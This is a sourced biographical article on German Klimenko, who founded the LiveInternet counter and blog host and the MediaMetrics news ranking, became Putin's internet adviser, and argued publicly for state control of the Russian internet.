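# German Klimenko: from LiveInternet founder to Putin's internet adviser

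## From bank programmer to owner of LiveInternet, 1983–2013

German Sergeyevich Klimenko, born in Moscow on 7 December 1966, is a Russian internet entrepreneur who advised President Vladimir Putin on the internet from January 2016 to June 2018. Before that he built website traffic counters, the blog host LiveInternet, and MediaMetrics, which ranks news articles by clicks from social networks. He now chairs the council of the Digital Economy Development Fund and comments on technology in the Russian media, in 2026 often on artificial intelligence. He moved from private internet business into the Kremlin while the Russian state was tightening its control of the internet, and he publicly argued for that control. When he was dismissed, Meduza's *Isolating the RuNet and banning online anonymity* (2018) said he stood out for "eagerly and openly supporting more censorship online".

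The Runet, the Russian-language part of the internet and the industry around it, extends beyond Russia. *Weblogs in Russland* (Apelt, 2007) reported that people in more than 90 countries wrote its blogs. *Public Discourse in the Russian Blogosphere* (Etling, Alexanyan et al., 2010) reported that Russia still did not technically filter the web in October 2010, although courts could shut single sites for extremism and providers had to give the security service access to their traffic. After the anti-government protests of 2011–12, new laws let the state ban websites, and Roskomnadzor, the communications and media regulator, gained growing powers to order providers to block them.

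### The army and the banks

Klimenko learned programming as an officer cadet at the Mozhaysky military engineering institute in Leningrad (now St Petersburg), where he studied software engineering from 1983 to 1988. The army then sent him to space units at Yelizovo, on the Kamchatka peninsula in the Russian Far East. He has spoken warmly of his service ever since. Meduza's *Meet Vladimir Putin's new Internet advisor* counted three mentions of it in two interviews from late 2015. In one, he recalled that officers had three days to consider a new appointment, and that everyone understood that the answer on the third day would be yes.

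In 1993 he became a programmer at a branch of a commercial bank from Irkutsk. By his own account he got the job through connections in banking, and he rose to deputy director of the branch. On the side he traded shares in MMM, the best-known Russian pyramid scheme of the decade. In 1995 he finished retraining as an economist at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, and founded an audit firm, RK-Audit. In 1996 he founded a legal agency and moved to Rossiysky Kredit, a larger bank, where he held a similar post until 2000.

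Shortly before the financial crisis of August 1998, Klimenko bought Kvota bank, later Ivy Bank, for a reported $700,000. The price comes from a single Russian press profile of January 2016, so it may be accurate only to an order of magnitude. He managed the bank from 2000 to 2008. The Russian central bank revoked its licence in 2017.

Klimenko started his first site directory in 1998 and for the next ten years ran websites while working in banking. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, later called him a banker by profession who, at the time of the 2011–12 protests, had yet to venture into "cyberspace issues in any capacity". That may be fair if it means public policy, but it is wrong as a description of his working life.

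### How a web counter works

He kept returning to one product, the web counter. This is a small piece of code on a web page that reports each visit to an outside server, which compiles the statistics. The site owner registers with the service, receives a few lines of code and pastes them into every page. When someone opens one of these pages, the browser fetches the text and pictures from the site's own server, and the counter's code makes it fetch one more small picture from a different server. LiveInternet's counter uses a server at the domain yadro.ru, according to *LiveInternet*, an entry in the security company Feroot's database of trackers.

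When a browser requests the counter's picture, the counting server can log the time, the address of the page, the type of browser and the network address of the reader's computer. Code in the page can add more. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, describes a small program that does this for Yandex.Metrica, a rival counter from the search company Yandex. By default, the program reads the page's address, title and referrer. The referrer is the page on which the reader clicked a link, so the site owner can see which search engine or other site the reader came from.

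The counting server also gives a browser a cookie, a short identifying text, on its first visit. The browser stores the cookie and returns it with each later request, so the server can match those requests to the same browser.

The server can use these records to count page views and unique visitors. Page views are the number of pages that browsers loaded. Unique visitors are, in practice, the number of different cookies. Suppose that on a Monday Anna opens eight pages of a site on her laptop and two more on her office computer. Boris opens one page. Vera opens four pages, deletes her cookies, and opens another two. The counter shows 17 page views (8 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 2) and five unique visitors, although only three people came, because Anna used two browsers and Vera's browser received a second cookie. If Boris returns on Tuesday and opens three pages, Tuesday has one unique visitor, but the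 two days together still have five. A month's unique visitors therefore can't be calculated by adding up the daily figures, since that would count returning visitors like Boris more than once.

A site looks bigger when its traffic is counted in page views rather than visitors. The owner of stanislaw.ru, a small personal site that used the HotLog counter, reported a daily average of 955 page views by 319 visitors for the spring and summer of 2006, or three pages per visitor. The site passed a million page views in September 2007 but didn't pass a million unique visitors until October 2010.

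The public ranking of sites may explain why an operator would give a counter away, since the ranking can bring in money. VK's *License agreement* for Top.Mail.Ru, a counter that descends from one of Klimenko's, defines a counter as software for collecting traffic statistics and organising a ranking of sites. LiveInternet's free version requires site owners to show the LiveInternet logo on every page it tracks, which serves as an advertisement to readers. If 10,000 sites carry the logo and each has 1,000 page views a day, browsers display it ten million times a day, and the operator pays nothing for the space. If one display in 5,000 leads to a click, the ranking gets 2,000 visits a day, and the operator can sell advertising there.

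The ranking also attracts new sites to the counter, since owners have to install it to be listed. The more sites the ranking covers, the more useful it is to advertisers deciding where to buy space, and the operator needs only some extra server capacity for each one. But anyone who profits from a high place has a reason to inflate the numbers, and the ranking is of very little use if people stop believing it.

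### List.ru and LiveInternet

The first internet businesses Klimenko created and ran were LBE, a banner system that placed advertising images on websites; TopList, a counter; and List.ru, a directory of sites with traffic statistics. He launched List.ru in August 1998, the month the Russian government defaulted on its debt. Many people still found websites by browsing directories then, and a directory could use traffic figures to distinguish popular sites from obscure ones.

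In 2000 he sold List.ru to the internet company Mail.ru for $1 million, according to the January 2016 profile. Mail.ru used List.ru to build its own counter and ranking, Top.Mail.Ru, which Mail.ru's successor, VK, still runs.

He then built a second counter business that competed with the one he had sold. In 2003 he launched a blog platform, Li.ru. In 2005 he merged it with his statistics project, Rax.ru, to form LiveInternet, which combined a counter, a public ranking of sites and a blog host. The counter and the blog host had little technical connection, but blogs generate many pages, which are useful to a company that already sells advertising based on traffic.

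According to Apelt, the number of Russian-language blogs had doubled every six months since 2003, reaching more than 2.86 million in October 2007, of which just under half were active. Fourteen companies hosted nearly all of them, and the overwhelming majority were on the American service LiveJournal, LiveInternet, Mail.ru's blogs or Diary.ru. LiveJournal was the most popular, partly because its servers were beyond the reach of the Russian authorities. LiveInternet did not have this protection, but LiveJournal was losing share to the Russian hosts.

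Three years later LiveInternet was still among the leaders. Etling and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Center collected data on about one million active blogs between May 2009 and September 2010 and found that LiveInternet, LiveJournal, Mail.ru's blogs and Yandex's Ya.ru together made up 70% of the network. They give no separate figure for LiveInternet. All four combined blog hosting with social networking, and their friends lists and communities encouraged people to link within the platform. Internet use was also growing quickly, from about 5% of Russians in 2002 to about 35% in 2010.

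Klimenko's LiveInternet was one of the largest blog hosts in the country, but the political arguments that worried the authorities mostly took place elsewhere. When Etling and colleagues mapped the 11,792 blogs at the centre of public discussion, the vast majority were on LiveJournal. Their method favoured LiveJournal somewhat, since it kept only blogs that linked to at least ten of the 4,000 most cited sources and so excluded people who wrote about politics without linking to anything. Still, an earlier survey points in a similar direction. In 2006 Yandex looked at the interests that LiveJournal and LiveInternet users listed in their profiles. Apelt reports that music, film, sex and books came top among users in their twenties, with cats also in the first ten and politics absent.

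The counter is still in use, though as a regional product. W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of traffic analysis tools for websites* lists LiveInternet on 0.4% of all websites on 23 August 2026, the same share as Top.Mail.Ru, the descendant of List.ru. Yandex.Metrica was on 3.5% and Google Analytics on 47.7%.

LiveInternet's worldwide share understates its popularity in the former Soviet Union, because hardly anyone uses it elsewhere. WMTips' *LiveInternet*, in data from June 2026, found the counter on 17,271 sites, 75% of them Russian and another 6.5% Ukrainian. They included the job site hh.ru, the news sites of RBC and RIA Novosti, and mail.ru, even though its owner runs a competing counter. Within Russia it was the third most common analytics tool, and overall it was five times as common as the old counter of the web portal Rambler, according to WMTips' *LiveInternet vs. Rambler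 Counter*. Its use is slowly declining. In figures for 2 May 2026, W3Techs (2026) showed 0.59% of sites switching from LiveInternet to another tool and 0.27% switching to it.

### Advertising and the Facebook fund

In 2005, the year of the merger, Klimenko also became a co-owner of 3DNews, an online publication about computer technology that dates from 1997. The site still appears to use the counter. *3dnews.ru* (2026), a 21 May scan by the privacy company Disconnect, recorded image requests to yadro.ru among the 148 trackers on the site's home page.

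In April 2009 Klimenko launched MediaTarget to try to earn more from LiveInternet's position. It was a system for "media-context" advertising, meaning banners matched to a page's subject or its reader's interests. A counter is a good base for such a system because, if the same code sits on a car site, a recipe site and a news site, the operator can use a cookie to connect one browser's visits to all three. An advertiser will pay more to show a car to a reader who has just been looking at cars. In January 2016, when Klimenko was about to pass some of his businesses to his son, Russian press reports cited an estimate by the brokerage FINAM that his internet assets were worth more than a billion roubles, about $13 million at the time. That total included MediaMetrics, and the reports do not show how much of it came from the counter and its advertising.

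By 2010 social networks were drawing the attention that blogs had held, and Klimenko turned to them. In July he published a ranking of Russian Facebook users, as Global Voices' *Russia* (2010) reported. First place went to Anna Chapman, one of ten Russian agents whom the United States had just arrested and sent home in an exchange. The ranking reused the List.ru idea of a public table that people would want to look at, and was based on another company's network.

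His other Facebook venture went badly. In the same month, he and a partner, Arthur Perepelkin, set up the Social Space Fund to invest in applications for the network. Russian news outlets gave its size as $10 million. By 10 September, they were reporting that the fund had found no projects. Its manager said there was no point in investing in losers, and Klimenko later conceded that the idea had failed because suitable projects did not exist. The search had lasted only six weeks, and it is hard to tell from outside whether suitable projects were really that scarce or the partners lost interest.

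Sergey Grebennikov, a later ally in dealings with the Kremlin, told Turovsky (2016), in *Putin's Internet guy*, that Klimenko had "caught the Internet virus" and delighted in anything new he could do with an iPhone. An unnamed acquaintance told Turovsky that Klimenko had always cared far more about working on internet regulation than about LiveInternet. The acquaintance was speaking after Klimenko's appointment as Putin's adviser, so hindsight may have shaped this account.

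## MediaMetrics and the road to the Kremlin, 2013–2015

In January 2014 Klimenko launched MediaMetrics, a news ranking based on clicks from social networks. He first built it for Sergey Kravtsov of Qip.ru, an internet company that then belonged to the media group RBC. When RBC sold Qip.ru, Klimenko kept the aggregator and ran it as his own product.

### Ranking news by clicks

LiveInternet supplied the data on traffic from social networks, according to Global Voices' *Russian Journalists, You're Now Being Ranked in Real Time* (2015). A web counter can collect this data from the referrer alone. If someone opens an article from a page on VKontakte, Facebook or Twitter, the server can add one click to the article's total for that network. MediaMetrics sorted the articles by their totals for the last hour, day or week. Readers could narrow the list by keyword, country, Russian region or social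 network, and another feature tracked mentions of political leaders. If LiveInternet's counter was the only source of data, an article on a site without the counter could not appear, however many people shared it.

The order can differ greatly from the one an editor would choose. An article on pensions might draw 20,000 readers in an hour from its newspaper's front page and only 300 from social networks, while a short item about a lost dog draws 2,500 readers, 2,000 of them from VKontakte. MediaMetrics would rank the dog story far above the pensions article. The newspaper's editor, choosing what readers ought to know, would probably do the reverse. A search engine would show either article only to someone who had entered a matching query.

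Yandex's aggregator, Yandex.News, worked from what the media published. An interviewee in The Moscow Times' *How a New Law Is Making It Difficult for Russia's News Aggregators* (2025) says an aggregator has to identify the important topics the media are writing about and where people can read about them. This method favours whoever publishes most. During the 2014 campaign for the Moscow city parliament, unknown local outlets swamped Muscovites' news feeds with stories of the mayor's successes. Misleading MediaMetrics in the same way would have required clicks instead of articles, for example from bots or people paid to follow links.

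MediaMetrics had about 80,000 daily users at the start of August 2014, and its audience had reached 300,000 by 8 October 2015. The second figure may not be a daily count, so the two may not be comparable.

In March 2015 Klimenko added a ranking of journalists, based on traffic to their articles from social networks. He argued that editors-in-chief no longer had absolute power and that media owners needed an "accurate and independent measure" of each journalist's effectiveness. The ranking depended on publishers tagging articles with the author's name in a particular way, which only some did. Global Voices reported that Klimenko also considered including prominent independent bloggers.

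Late in 2015 Roskomnadzor registered a MediaMetrics cable television channel. The aggregator eventually became the basis for a broadcasting business aimed at managers, specialists and civil servants. In a presentation, MediaMetrics (2018) advertised more than 150 programmes and 200 presenters, most of them experts rather than journalists.

### "Our product"

Klimenko owned both the counter that supplied the data and the site that published the ranking, so outsiders had to trust his numbers. Meduza wrote in December 2015 that the site "claims to measure" traffic to news stories. He could also decide which outlets to include, and at least twice the service left some out for reasons unrelated to clicks.

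After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and an information war began between Russia and Ukraine, Klimenko removed all Ukrainian media from the aggregator. This was his own editorial decision, although the service was supposed to rely on click counts instead of an editor. It is unclear how long the removal lasted or how complete it was. At the end of March 2015 the site still offered Ukraine as a country filter, though the filter may have covered readers in Ukraine or Russian-language stories about the country.

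MediaMetrics also briefly excluded the independent television channel TV Rain (Dozhd in Russian) after a quarrel. State television's news site sided with MediaMetrics and suggested that TV Rain had rushed to accuse the service after losing first place in the ranking. The quarrel does not seem to have done lasting damage, since Klimenko gave the channel an interview within days of Putin's job offer.

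The third dispute was about the Kremlin. In 2015 the hacking group Anonymous International published several batches of messages it attributed to Timur Prokopenko, an official in the Presidential Administration. In one, Prokopenko called MediaMetrics "our product". Meduza's *Data-leaking group releases thousands of text messages revealing mechanics of Kremlin censorship* (2015) reported that he had managed the Kremlin's internet policy from 2012 until December 2014.

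At least some of the published messages are real, since Nikolai Molibog, the general director of RBC, confirmed his own exchanges with Prokopenko. But the journalist Yekaterina Vinokurova alleged that someone had forged part of hers, according to Global Voices' *Who the Hell Keeps Leaking Kremlin Correspondence?* (2015). The group also sold its services, starting at around $30,000 according to one member, so it may have had motives other than disclosure. Molibog's confirmation makes it more likely that the remark about MediaMetrics is authentic, but does not prove it.

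If Prokopenko wrote it, he regarded the aggregator as in some sense the Kremlin's. "Our" could mean that his department had paid for it, that he expected favours from its owner, or only that he considered Klimenko an ally. The phrase is not evidence of a shareholding, a payment or an order to move a story up or down, and the aggregator's origin at Qip.ru suggests a commercial project.

Still, Prokopenko could put pressure on a company without owning it. In the leaked texts, he questioned Molibog about RBC's stories on activists in Siberia and half-empty aid convoys to eastern Ukraine. He also talked the deputy head of Roskomnadzor out of blocking the BBC's Russian site by warning that Britain might retaliate against the Russian state channel RT. An official with such access could have influenced MediaMetrics informally, and readers would have had no way to notice if Klimenko had changed the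 order of the list.

Klimenko presented the service as a neutral tool, and it may well have been neutral for most of the articles on it. Removing Ukrainian media is stronger evidence against him than the leak, because he made that decision himself.

### From trade association to the IRI

By the time MediaMetrics appeared, Klimenko had begun to represent other people's businesses as well as his own. The Association for the Development of Electronic Commerce, a group of small and medium-sized online shops, made him its president in June 2013. Early in 2014 he joined the Leaders Club of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, which the government created to improve conditions for business and whose supervisory board Putin chairs. In August 2014 Klimenko also became chairman of AllinOne Network, a company developing online sales for pharmacies, which gave him a commercial interest in digital medicine.

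The main lobby of the larger internet companies was the Russian Association for Electronic Communications (RAEC). In 2013 Klimenko said that "RAEC had been absorbed into the state", though it is unclear whether he meant this as a complaint. RAEC did work for public bodies, including the "Active Citizens" project for the Moscow mayor's office and the design of a website for the Federal Migration Service, both of which it took on in 2015. Klimenko was soon working closely with RAEC's director, Sergey Plugotarenko. Turovsky noticed that by early 2016 a cardboard figure of Klimenko stood at the entrance to RAEC's office.

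To explain why the industry needed someone to speak for it, Klimenko liked to tell a story from the debates on a law to regulate bloggers. At a meeting of the Civic Chamber, a state advisory body, he and his colleagues offered to email their own version of the bill to its drafters. The member of parliament who had proposed the bill replied that he had no email address.

In the autumn of 2014 Plugotarenko and Sergey Grebennikov, who ran the Russian Center for Information Technologies, an organisation that promotes internet use, sent the Kremlin a paper on the development of the Runet. They also invited Vyacheslav Volodin, the deputy head of the Presidential Administration, to their annual conference. Volodin came on 10 November and met representatives of about 30 internet companies behind closed doors for two and a half hours. Plugotarenko told Turovsky that they discussed the bans and regulations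 introduced since 2012. He thought Volodin "hadn't fully understood everything" but was very interested, especially in e-commerce. Volodin may also have had political reasons to be interested. A few months earlier, investigators had approached the payment service Yandex.Money about money the opposition politician Alexei Navalny had raised through it for his 2013 campaign for mayor of Moscow.

Towards the end of the meeting, Plugotarenko proposed that they continue the dialogue. Volodin called this an "excellent initiative" and approved the creation of the Internet Development Institute (IRI), which was to advise the authorities on the internet and make proposals on behalf of the whole industry. Klimenko, Plugotarenko and Grebennikov set it up with the Media-Communications Union, which represents telecommunications companies, and the Internet Initiatives Development Fund, a start-up investor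 founded at Putin's request. Klimenko became head of the IRI in February 2015, and it started work in April with him as chairman of its council, a post he held until December 2017.

A manager at a leading internet company told Turovsky that the industry could have reached the government without the IRI, but that "a personal channel of communication doesn't hurt". Grebennikov denied that the Kremlin gave the institute orders and said it would never call black white. Artyom Kozlyuk, the head of Roskomsvoboda, a group that monitors internet freedom in Russia, called the IRI loyal and "approved by the powers that be".

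### The road maps

The IRI spent most of 2015 drawing up "road maps", plans for bringing the internet into parts of the economy and public services that still made little use of it. It collected proposals from several hundred experts, including some from major Russian companies and government agencies. After six months they had a plan with ten main directions, according to the Coordination Center for TLD RU/РФ's *State support for Internet industry*. The Coordination Center, which manages Russia's national internet domains, organised the forum where the IRI presented the results.

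For healthcare, the group proposed electronic hospital records. Such proposals were fairly uncontroversial and suited an industry that wanted new customers. The choice of experts was less neutral, since they included Ilya Podsevatkin and Kirill Grinchenko of MediaGvardiya, an activist group that had persuaded a court to block the VKontakte page of Deti-404, a project that helps LGBT teenagers.

Several of the IRI's founders had a stake in its recommendations. In July 2015 the Internet Initiatives Development Fund suggested that the government ban torrents, a method of file sharing in which users download pieces of a file from one another. The fund argued that officials could do this by amending existing regulations, and that Russia's market for legal content would grow. Meduza's *The next thing banned on the Russian Internet could be torrent downloads* (2015) reported that the fund had invested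 in Oppty, a start-up whose technology was meant to block torrent transfers. Russian courts could already order a site permanently blocked after two copyright violations, but this did not stop users from passing files directly to each other.

In October the IRI went further and proposed banning UDP (User Datagram Protocol), one of the two main methods programs use to send data across the internet. Torrent programs use UDP, but so do internet calls, online games and most of the look-ups that turn a website's name into a network address. A ban would have disrupted all of these, while torrent users could have kept sharing files over TCP, the other main method.

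The drafters may have meant only the torrent traffic that runs over UDP. Providers would then have needed equipment to separate it from other traffic, which is close to what Oppty was trying to build. Klimenko doubted that blocking worked against piracy. In an interview that December, he opposed blocking Rutracker, a large torrent site, because "people easily learn how to bypass blockings", Meduza reported. This was the only restriction he objected to in the two interviews Meduza examined.

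The Internet Economy Forum opened in Moscow on 21 December 2015. Volodin gave the first speech and promised that the state would do everything it could to keep the internet's development self-regulated. The Coordination Center's director, Andrey Vorobyev, offered his own organisation as a good example of self-regulation, adding that the communications ministry had just become one of its co-founders and would take more part in strategic decisions. The president based most of his orders after the forum on the road maps.

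### The offer of 22 December

On the second day of the forum, Putin met a small group from the industry that included Klimenko, Arkady Volozh of Yandex, Dmitry Grishin of Mail.ru, Alexander Mammut of Rambler&Co, Natalya Kasperskaya of the security company InfoWatch, and Molibog of RBC. Volodin was also there.

At the end, in Turovsky's account, Putin asked whether they knew anyone they trusted absolutely, who understood the whole range of problems and could promote their ideas in parliament, the Kremlin and the regions. Nobody answered, and Putin laughed. Volozh then pointed at Klimenko and suggested "the person who brought us all here". Putin asked Klimenko what he did, and Klimenko said he had his own internet project. Putin offered him a job in the Kremlin on the spot. Klimenko asked for time to think and talk to his family.

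Putin told the full forum about the offer that day without naming Klimenko. In the transcript, Kremlin.ru's *[Putin at] First Russian Internet Economy Forum* (2015), he speaks of "one of your colleagues, whom I invited to work at the Presidential Executive Office". This colleague would work with Igor Shchegolev, a presidential aide and former minister, to promote the industry's proposals in the Kremlin, the government and the regions. TASS's *Putin agrees with idea of preferences for Russian Internet business* identified the colleague as Klimenko. In the same speech Putin agreed to consider advantages for Russian internet companies, provided these did not break Russia's World Trade Organization commitments.

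Klimenko said afterwards that "it all happened very unexpectedly". One of Turovsky's unnamed sources supported this, saying Klimenko was worn out by the IRI and by constant contact with Volodin, and had hoped only for a meeting with the president and a statement of support for the institute. Others thought Volodin had planned the appointment. A top manager at a leading internet company, also unnamed, told Turovsky it was "purely Volodin's doing". Kozlyuk believed the founders had set up the IRI so that Klimenko could appear before Putin as the head of the whole industry.

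The circumstances fit Kozlyuk's view fairly well. Volodin had approved the institute, dealt with Klimenko throughout the year and opened the forum, and he was in the room when Putin asked his question. Putin's apparent ignorance of Klimenko's work is weak evidence of spontaneity. East-West Digital News' *Putin* reported that Klimenko had been among the leading figures at another internet forum where Putin spoke in June 2014. Putin may well not have remembered him, though. But neither Kozlyuk nor the manager claimed to have seen a plan, and Volozh, who pointed to Klimenko, ran a private company.

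Both sides may have been right, since Volodin could have prepared the appointment without telling Klimenko. An acquaintance told Turovsky that Klimenko had "always wanted and strived for this outcome", so only the timing of the offer may have surprised him.

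## Presidential adviser on the internet, 2016–2018

Putin signed an order on 4 January 2016 naming Klimenko an adviser to the president. The order listed no duties, as Global Voices' *Arrrrrr! Putin's New Internet Advisor Tied to Online Piracy* noted. An adviser can report to the president, make proposals and set up working groups to prepare them, but he cannot issue rules or order anyone to block a site. Klishin (2016), in *Web of Control*, cautioned that Russian presidential advisers "don't necessarily make policy".

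Grebennikov, Klimenko's ally from the IRI, told Turovsky that the job was to keep the president informed and did not call for public activity. Another associate thought Klimenko was aiming for a ministry, where he could make decisions himself instead of carrying papers to the right offices. Klimenko told the BBC's Russian service that he would mediate between lawmakers and the internet industry, direct state spending on software, and promote online payments and education. In his first month he gave nearly a dozen long interviews. In early February he said he had not seen Putin since the appointment, though he believed merely having an adviser made the president's work "significantly easier".

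### Torrnado.ru

On 18 January the business daily Vedomosti reported, citing two unnamed acquaintances of Klimenko, that he had owned Torrnado.ru, a site for finding torrents of films and series. TNW's *Russia’s new internet chief reportedly owned a torrent site* (2016) also summarised documentary evidence linking him to the site. A company called ECO PC had bought Torrnado.ru, and the woman who registered that company later ran the MediaMetrics television channel as Klimenko's employee. The site had nearly 1.3 million registered members, and its home page offered pirated copies of Hollywood films, including *Ant-Man*, when Global Voices looked at it.

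Klimenko's replies were not entirely consistent. On Facebook he called the article a denunciation and wrote that owning a torrent site was legal if the owner cooperated with copyright holders, which did not deny that he owned the site. He told a radio station that he was not the owner "in a legal sense" and that the site belonged to ECO PC, but did not explain his role in that company, The Moscow Times reported. Later he said the site had nothing to do with him or his son, but admitted that he worked with it and called its owners good acquaintances. The shared employee makes some business connection very likely, but does not establish who controlled the site or took the profits.

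The day before the article appeared, Klimenko announced that he would transfer many of his businesses to his son. According to SC Magazine, he could not legally keep them while in office. His son received MediaMetrics, among other assets, and Vedomosti's sources expected Torrnado.ru to follow. Such a transfer may satisfy the law, but the family keeps the same financial interest in what Klimenko recommends.

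He was in fact making recommendations on piracy that month. On 10 January he told the radio station Echo of Moscow that copyright was not his responsibility. Four days later he told a news agency that Russia should put off strict copyright enforcement until the recession ended, because people should not "terrorize everyone unnecessarily" in bad times. He had also opposed blocking torrent sites before his appointment. A person can doubt that blocking works without owning such a site, but it was still a strange subject for him to give advice on.

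### What he argued for

Klimenko's best-known argument was that Russian sites would gain advertising if the state shut out Google and Facebook. Russian companies were paying both to reach Russian readers. They would still need to advertise, so they would have to buy the space from Russian sites. "If we close the virtual borders, all our websites win," he told the BBC, naming Yandex and Mail.ru, according to Meduza's *Putin's new Internet adviser explains how Russia could benefit*.

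This assumes that they would keep spending about the same amount. With its main rival gone, Yandex could raise its prices, and an online shop that had found customers cheaply through Google might advertise less. Klimenko saw part of the problem, saying that business "always seeks a monopoly" and asking whether enough competition would remain if Russia "went the Chinese route". Klishin reported that the heads of companies expected to benefit, such as Yandex and VKontakte, had indicated they would actively oppose measures to crush their foreign competitors.

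He also argued that American companies were a security risk, although he still used Gmail on a MacBook himself. Khrennikov and Kravchenko (2016), in *Putin's New Internet Czar Wants Apple and Google to Pay More Taxes*, quoted his complaint that Google answered 32,000 requests a year from American law enforcement but would not answer one from Russia. He said Microsoft and Google had "reached the point of no return" when they obeyed sanctions and stopped doing business with Crimea. He compared Russia to a wife who has seen her husband with another woman and can no longer trust him.

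He made a similar demand of the messaging app Telegram, saying it would "start to cooperate, or it will be closed". He argued that absolute anonymity helped criminals and that in future no state would allow anonymous messengers. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, replied that police access to private correspondence would create a black market in personal data, and that Telegram would not give personal details or encryption keys to third parties. The two men disagreed about whether only the police would have access. Klimenko likened state intervention online to detectives knocking at the door. The comparison is weak because a resident knows when a detective has called, while someone with a messenger's keys could read many people's messages without their knowledge.

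Klimenko objected to Bitcoin on the grounds that a sovereign state has its own borders and currency. He said it would be counterfeiting if a state let money issued by "unknown persons" circulate. In June 2016 he called cryptocurrency and blockchain, the shared ledger it runs on, "a big virus", according to ForkLog's *Russian President’s Internet Advisor Calls Blockchain and Cryptocurrencies a Virus* (2016). But he allowed that the technology might work within a single country's central bank, so he objected more to who issued the money than to the software.

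Klimenko refused to take up the cases of people jailed for their posts. "I am not the ombudsman," he told Echo of Moscow. He said two-year sentences for a retweet were "not my problem" and that his only area was economics. Global Voices' *Who Protects the Rights of Russian Internet Users?* pointed out that Russia's internet ombudsman, Dmitry Marinichev, did not want the job either, since he dealt with complaints from businesses and referred citizens to human rights organisations. Klimenko did not keep to economics, as his remarks on Telegram show.

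Artyom Kozlyuk of Roskomsvoboda expected the state to move that year against VPNs and the Tor browser, tools that let people hide where they connect from and reach blocked sites. Turovsky found partial support for this in the orders Putin issued after the December forum, including one in which he told the Federal Security Service (FSB) to change the rules on encryption. Klimenko said the orders to the FSB had nothing to do with him.

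He did not support every restriction. In March 2016 the foreign ministry proposed total control of the internet to fight terrorism. Klimenko answered that one might as well ban kitchen knives to prevent domestic crime, according to a report on the website Omiliya. He also thought total control was technically impossible at the time.

### Eight orders and two laws

The Kremlin published Putin's orders at the end of January 2016. Eight of them named Klimenko. He still chaired the council of the IRI, whose road maps had supplied most of the orders' content, so he was carrying out proposals he had helped to make. He told Turovsky that his working groups would finish before the 1 June deadline, though The Washington Times (2016) reported that one order gave him and six federal agencies until 1 September to propose how to put Russian and foreign internet companies on an equal footing.

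That order was mainly about value-added tax (VAT). Russian companies paid 18% on digital products such as apps, games and films, while foreign companies mostly paid nothing. To keep 100 roubles from a game, a Russian shop had to charge 118, while Google Play could charge 100. Klimenko complained that buyers paid VAT on apps everywhere in Europe, "but not here in our banana republic".

Andrei Lugovoi, a member of parliament, sponsored the bill that made the tax law; Klimenko did not. Lawmakers had introduced it about two months before Putin's orders. It covered up to 300 billion roubles a year of foreign companies' revenue, which at 18% would mean at most 54 billion roubles in tax. The lower house approved it at second reading on 8 June, according to KPMG's *Новые правила налогообложения НДС электронных услуг* (2016). It became Federal Law 244-FZ on 3 July, before Klimenko's group had to submit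 its proposals, and was due to take effect in January 2017. The IRI's recommendation and Klimenko's campaigning may have helped, but the government had its largest deficit in six years and needed the money anyway.

A separate tax on goods from foreign online shops would have mattered more to the small Russian retailers whose association Klimenko had led, but it progressed more slowly. The Moscow Times' *Putin Wants VAT for Foreign Internet Shops* (2016) reported that in November 2016 Putin was still telling the government to draft it, and that Russia had to agree on it with its partners in the Eurasian Economic Union.

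Klimenko promised more import substitution in software than the state delivered. In February 2016 he called it "inevitable" that state networks would switch from Windows to a Linux-based system, and said 22,000 municipal governments were ready to do so immediately. Two years later, after the United States barred federal agencies from using the Russian company Kaspersky Lab's anti-virus software, he said Moscow might retaliate by banning all Microsoft software, a threat that made sense only if Russians still used a lot of it.

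He was closer to the drafting of a law on telemedicine, or remote medical care. Doctors could legally consult each other remotely but could not diagnose patients or prescribe for them online. Reznik reported in *The prospects for telemedicine are amazing* that in April 2016 a working group under Klimenko, called Internet+Medicine, was planning to legalise online consultations, introduce electronic prescriptions and certify pharmacies for online trading. Klimenko had headed the board of AllinOne Network, a company in the online pharmacy sales business, since 2014. The Health Ministry was also preparing its own bill.

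The industry's bill reached parliament on 30 May, two days before Putin's deadline. The IRI, the Internet Initiatives Development Fund and Yandex had helped draft it, according to *New Bill on Telemedicine is Submitted to the Russian Parliament* (Gulyaeva, Sedykh and Ermakov, 2016). The bill left the detailed rules, including the list of conditions doctors could treat remotely, to later regulations. It differed from the ministry's bill mainly in allowing remote medical intervention, as EWDN's *Dial-a-doc* explained. Klimenko urged parliament to hurry, using the same argument about foreign competitors that he had made about advertising. Russia could still have "Yandex-medicine or Rambler-medicine", he said, but two more years of delay would bring "Google-medicine and Apple-medicine". He told TASS that telemedicine already existed in practice and that the law would mainly legalise it.

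The result was Federal Law 242-FZ of 29 July 2017, most of which took effect in January 2018. A doctor may now advise a patient online about prevention or collect information on symptoms, but must first see the patient in person before monitoring their blood pressure remotely. Legislators added this condition because the medical profession had misgivings, according to Pepeliaev Group's *Telemedicine technologies have been legalised for usage in healthcare* (2017). They also worried that private intermediaries would press unnecessary services on patients.

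The law's title is much closer to the title of the ministry's draft than to that of the industry's bill, which suggests that parliament worked from the ministry's text. Klimenko's group probably helped put the subject on the agenda, but it lost at least part of the argument over remote treatment.

### "Ready for any action"

In late 2016 Klimenko began warning that the West might cut Russia off from the global internet. He cited this risk to defend the law that made companies store Russians' personal data inside the country. In a January 2017 lecture at the General Staff, he recommended learning from China, which was "less squeamish about public opinion" and had restricted the internet after evaluating the threat.

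On 5 March 2018, two weeks before the presidential election, the pro-Kremlin channel NTV broadcast Klimenko's most widely reported remark on the subject: "Technically, we are ready for any action now." He was talking about a Western attack, not a Russian decision to leave. In the same interview, he said someone could "just push a button and turn a country into an outcast". RFE/RL's *Putin Adviser Says Russia Ready To Deal With Internet Cutoff* noted that no Western government had threatened to do so. Klimenko was less confident than the headlines suggested. The Moscow Times (2018) quoted him as saying "we've been promised that it will be painless", but he was not sure it would be, and he expected difficulties for Russians who hosted their sites abroad.

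Klimenko said Russia was not choosing "extreme options like in North Korea or Cuba". Meduza's *A Kremlin advisor claims Russia is ready to weather the West’s Internet* (2018) gave two motives for the preparations: the government feared that Western countries might disconnect Russia, and it might also want to cut the connection itself in a political crisis to slow the spread of information. The same equipment could serve both purposes.

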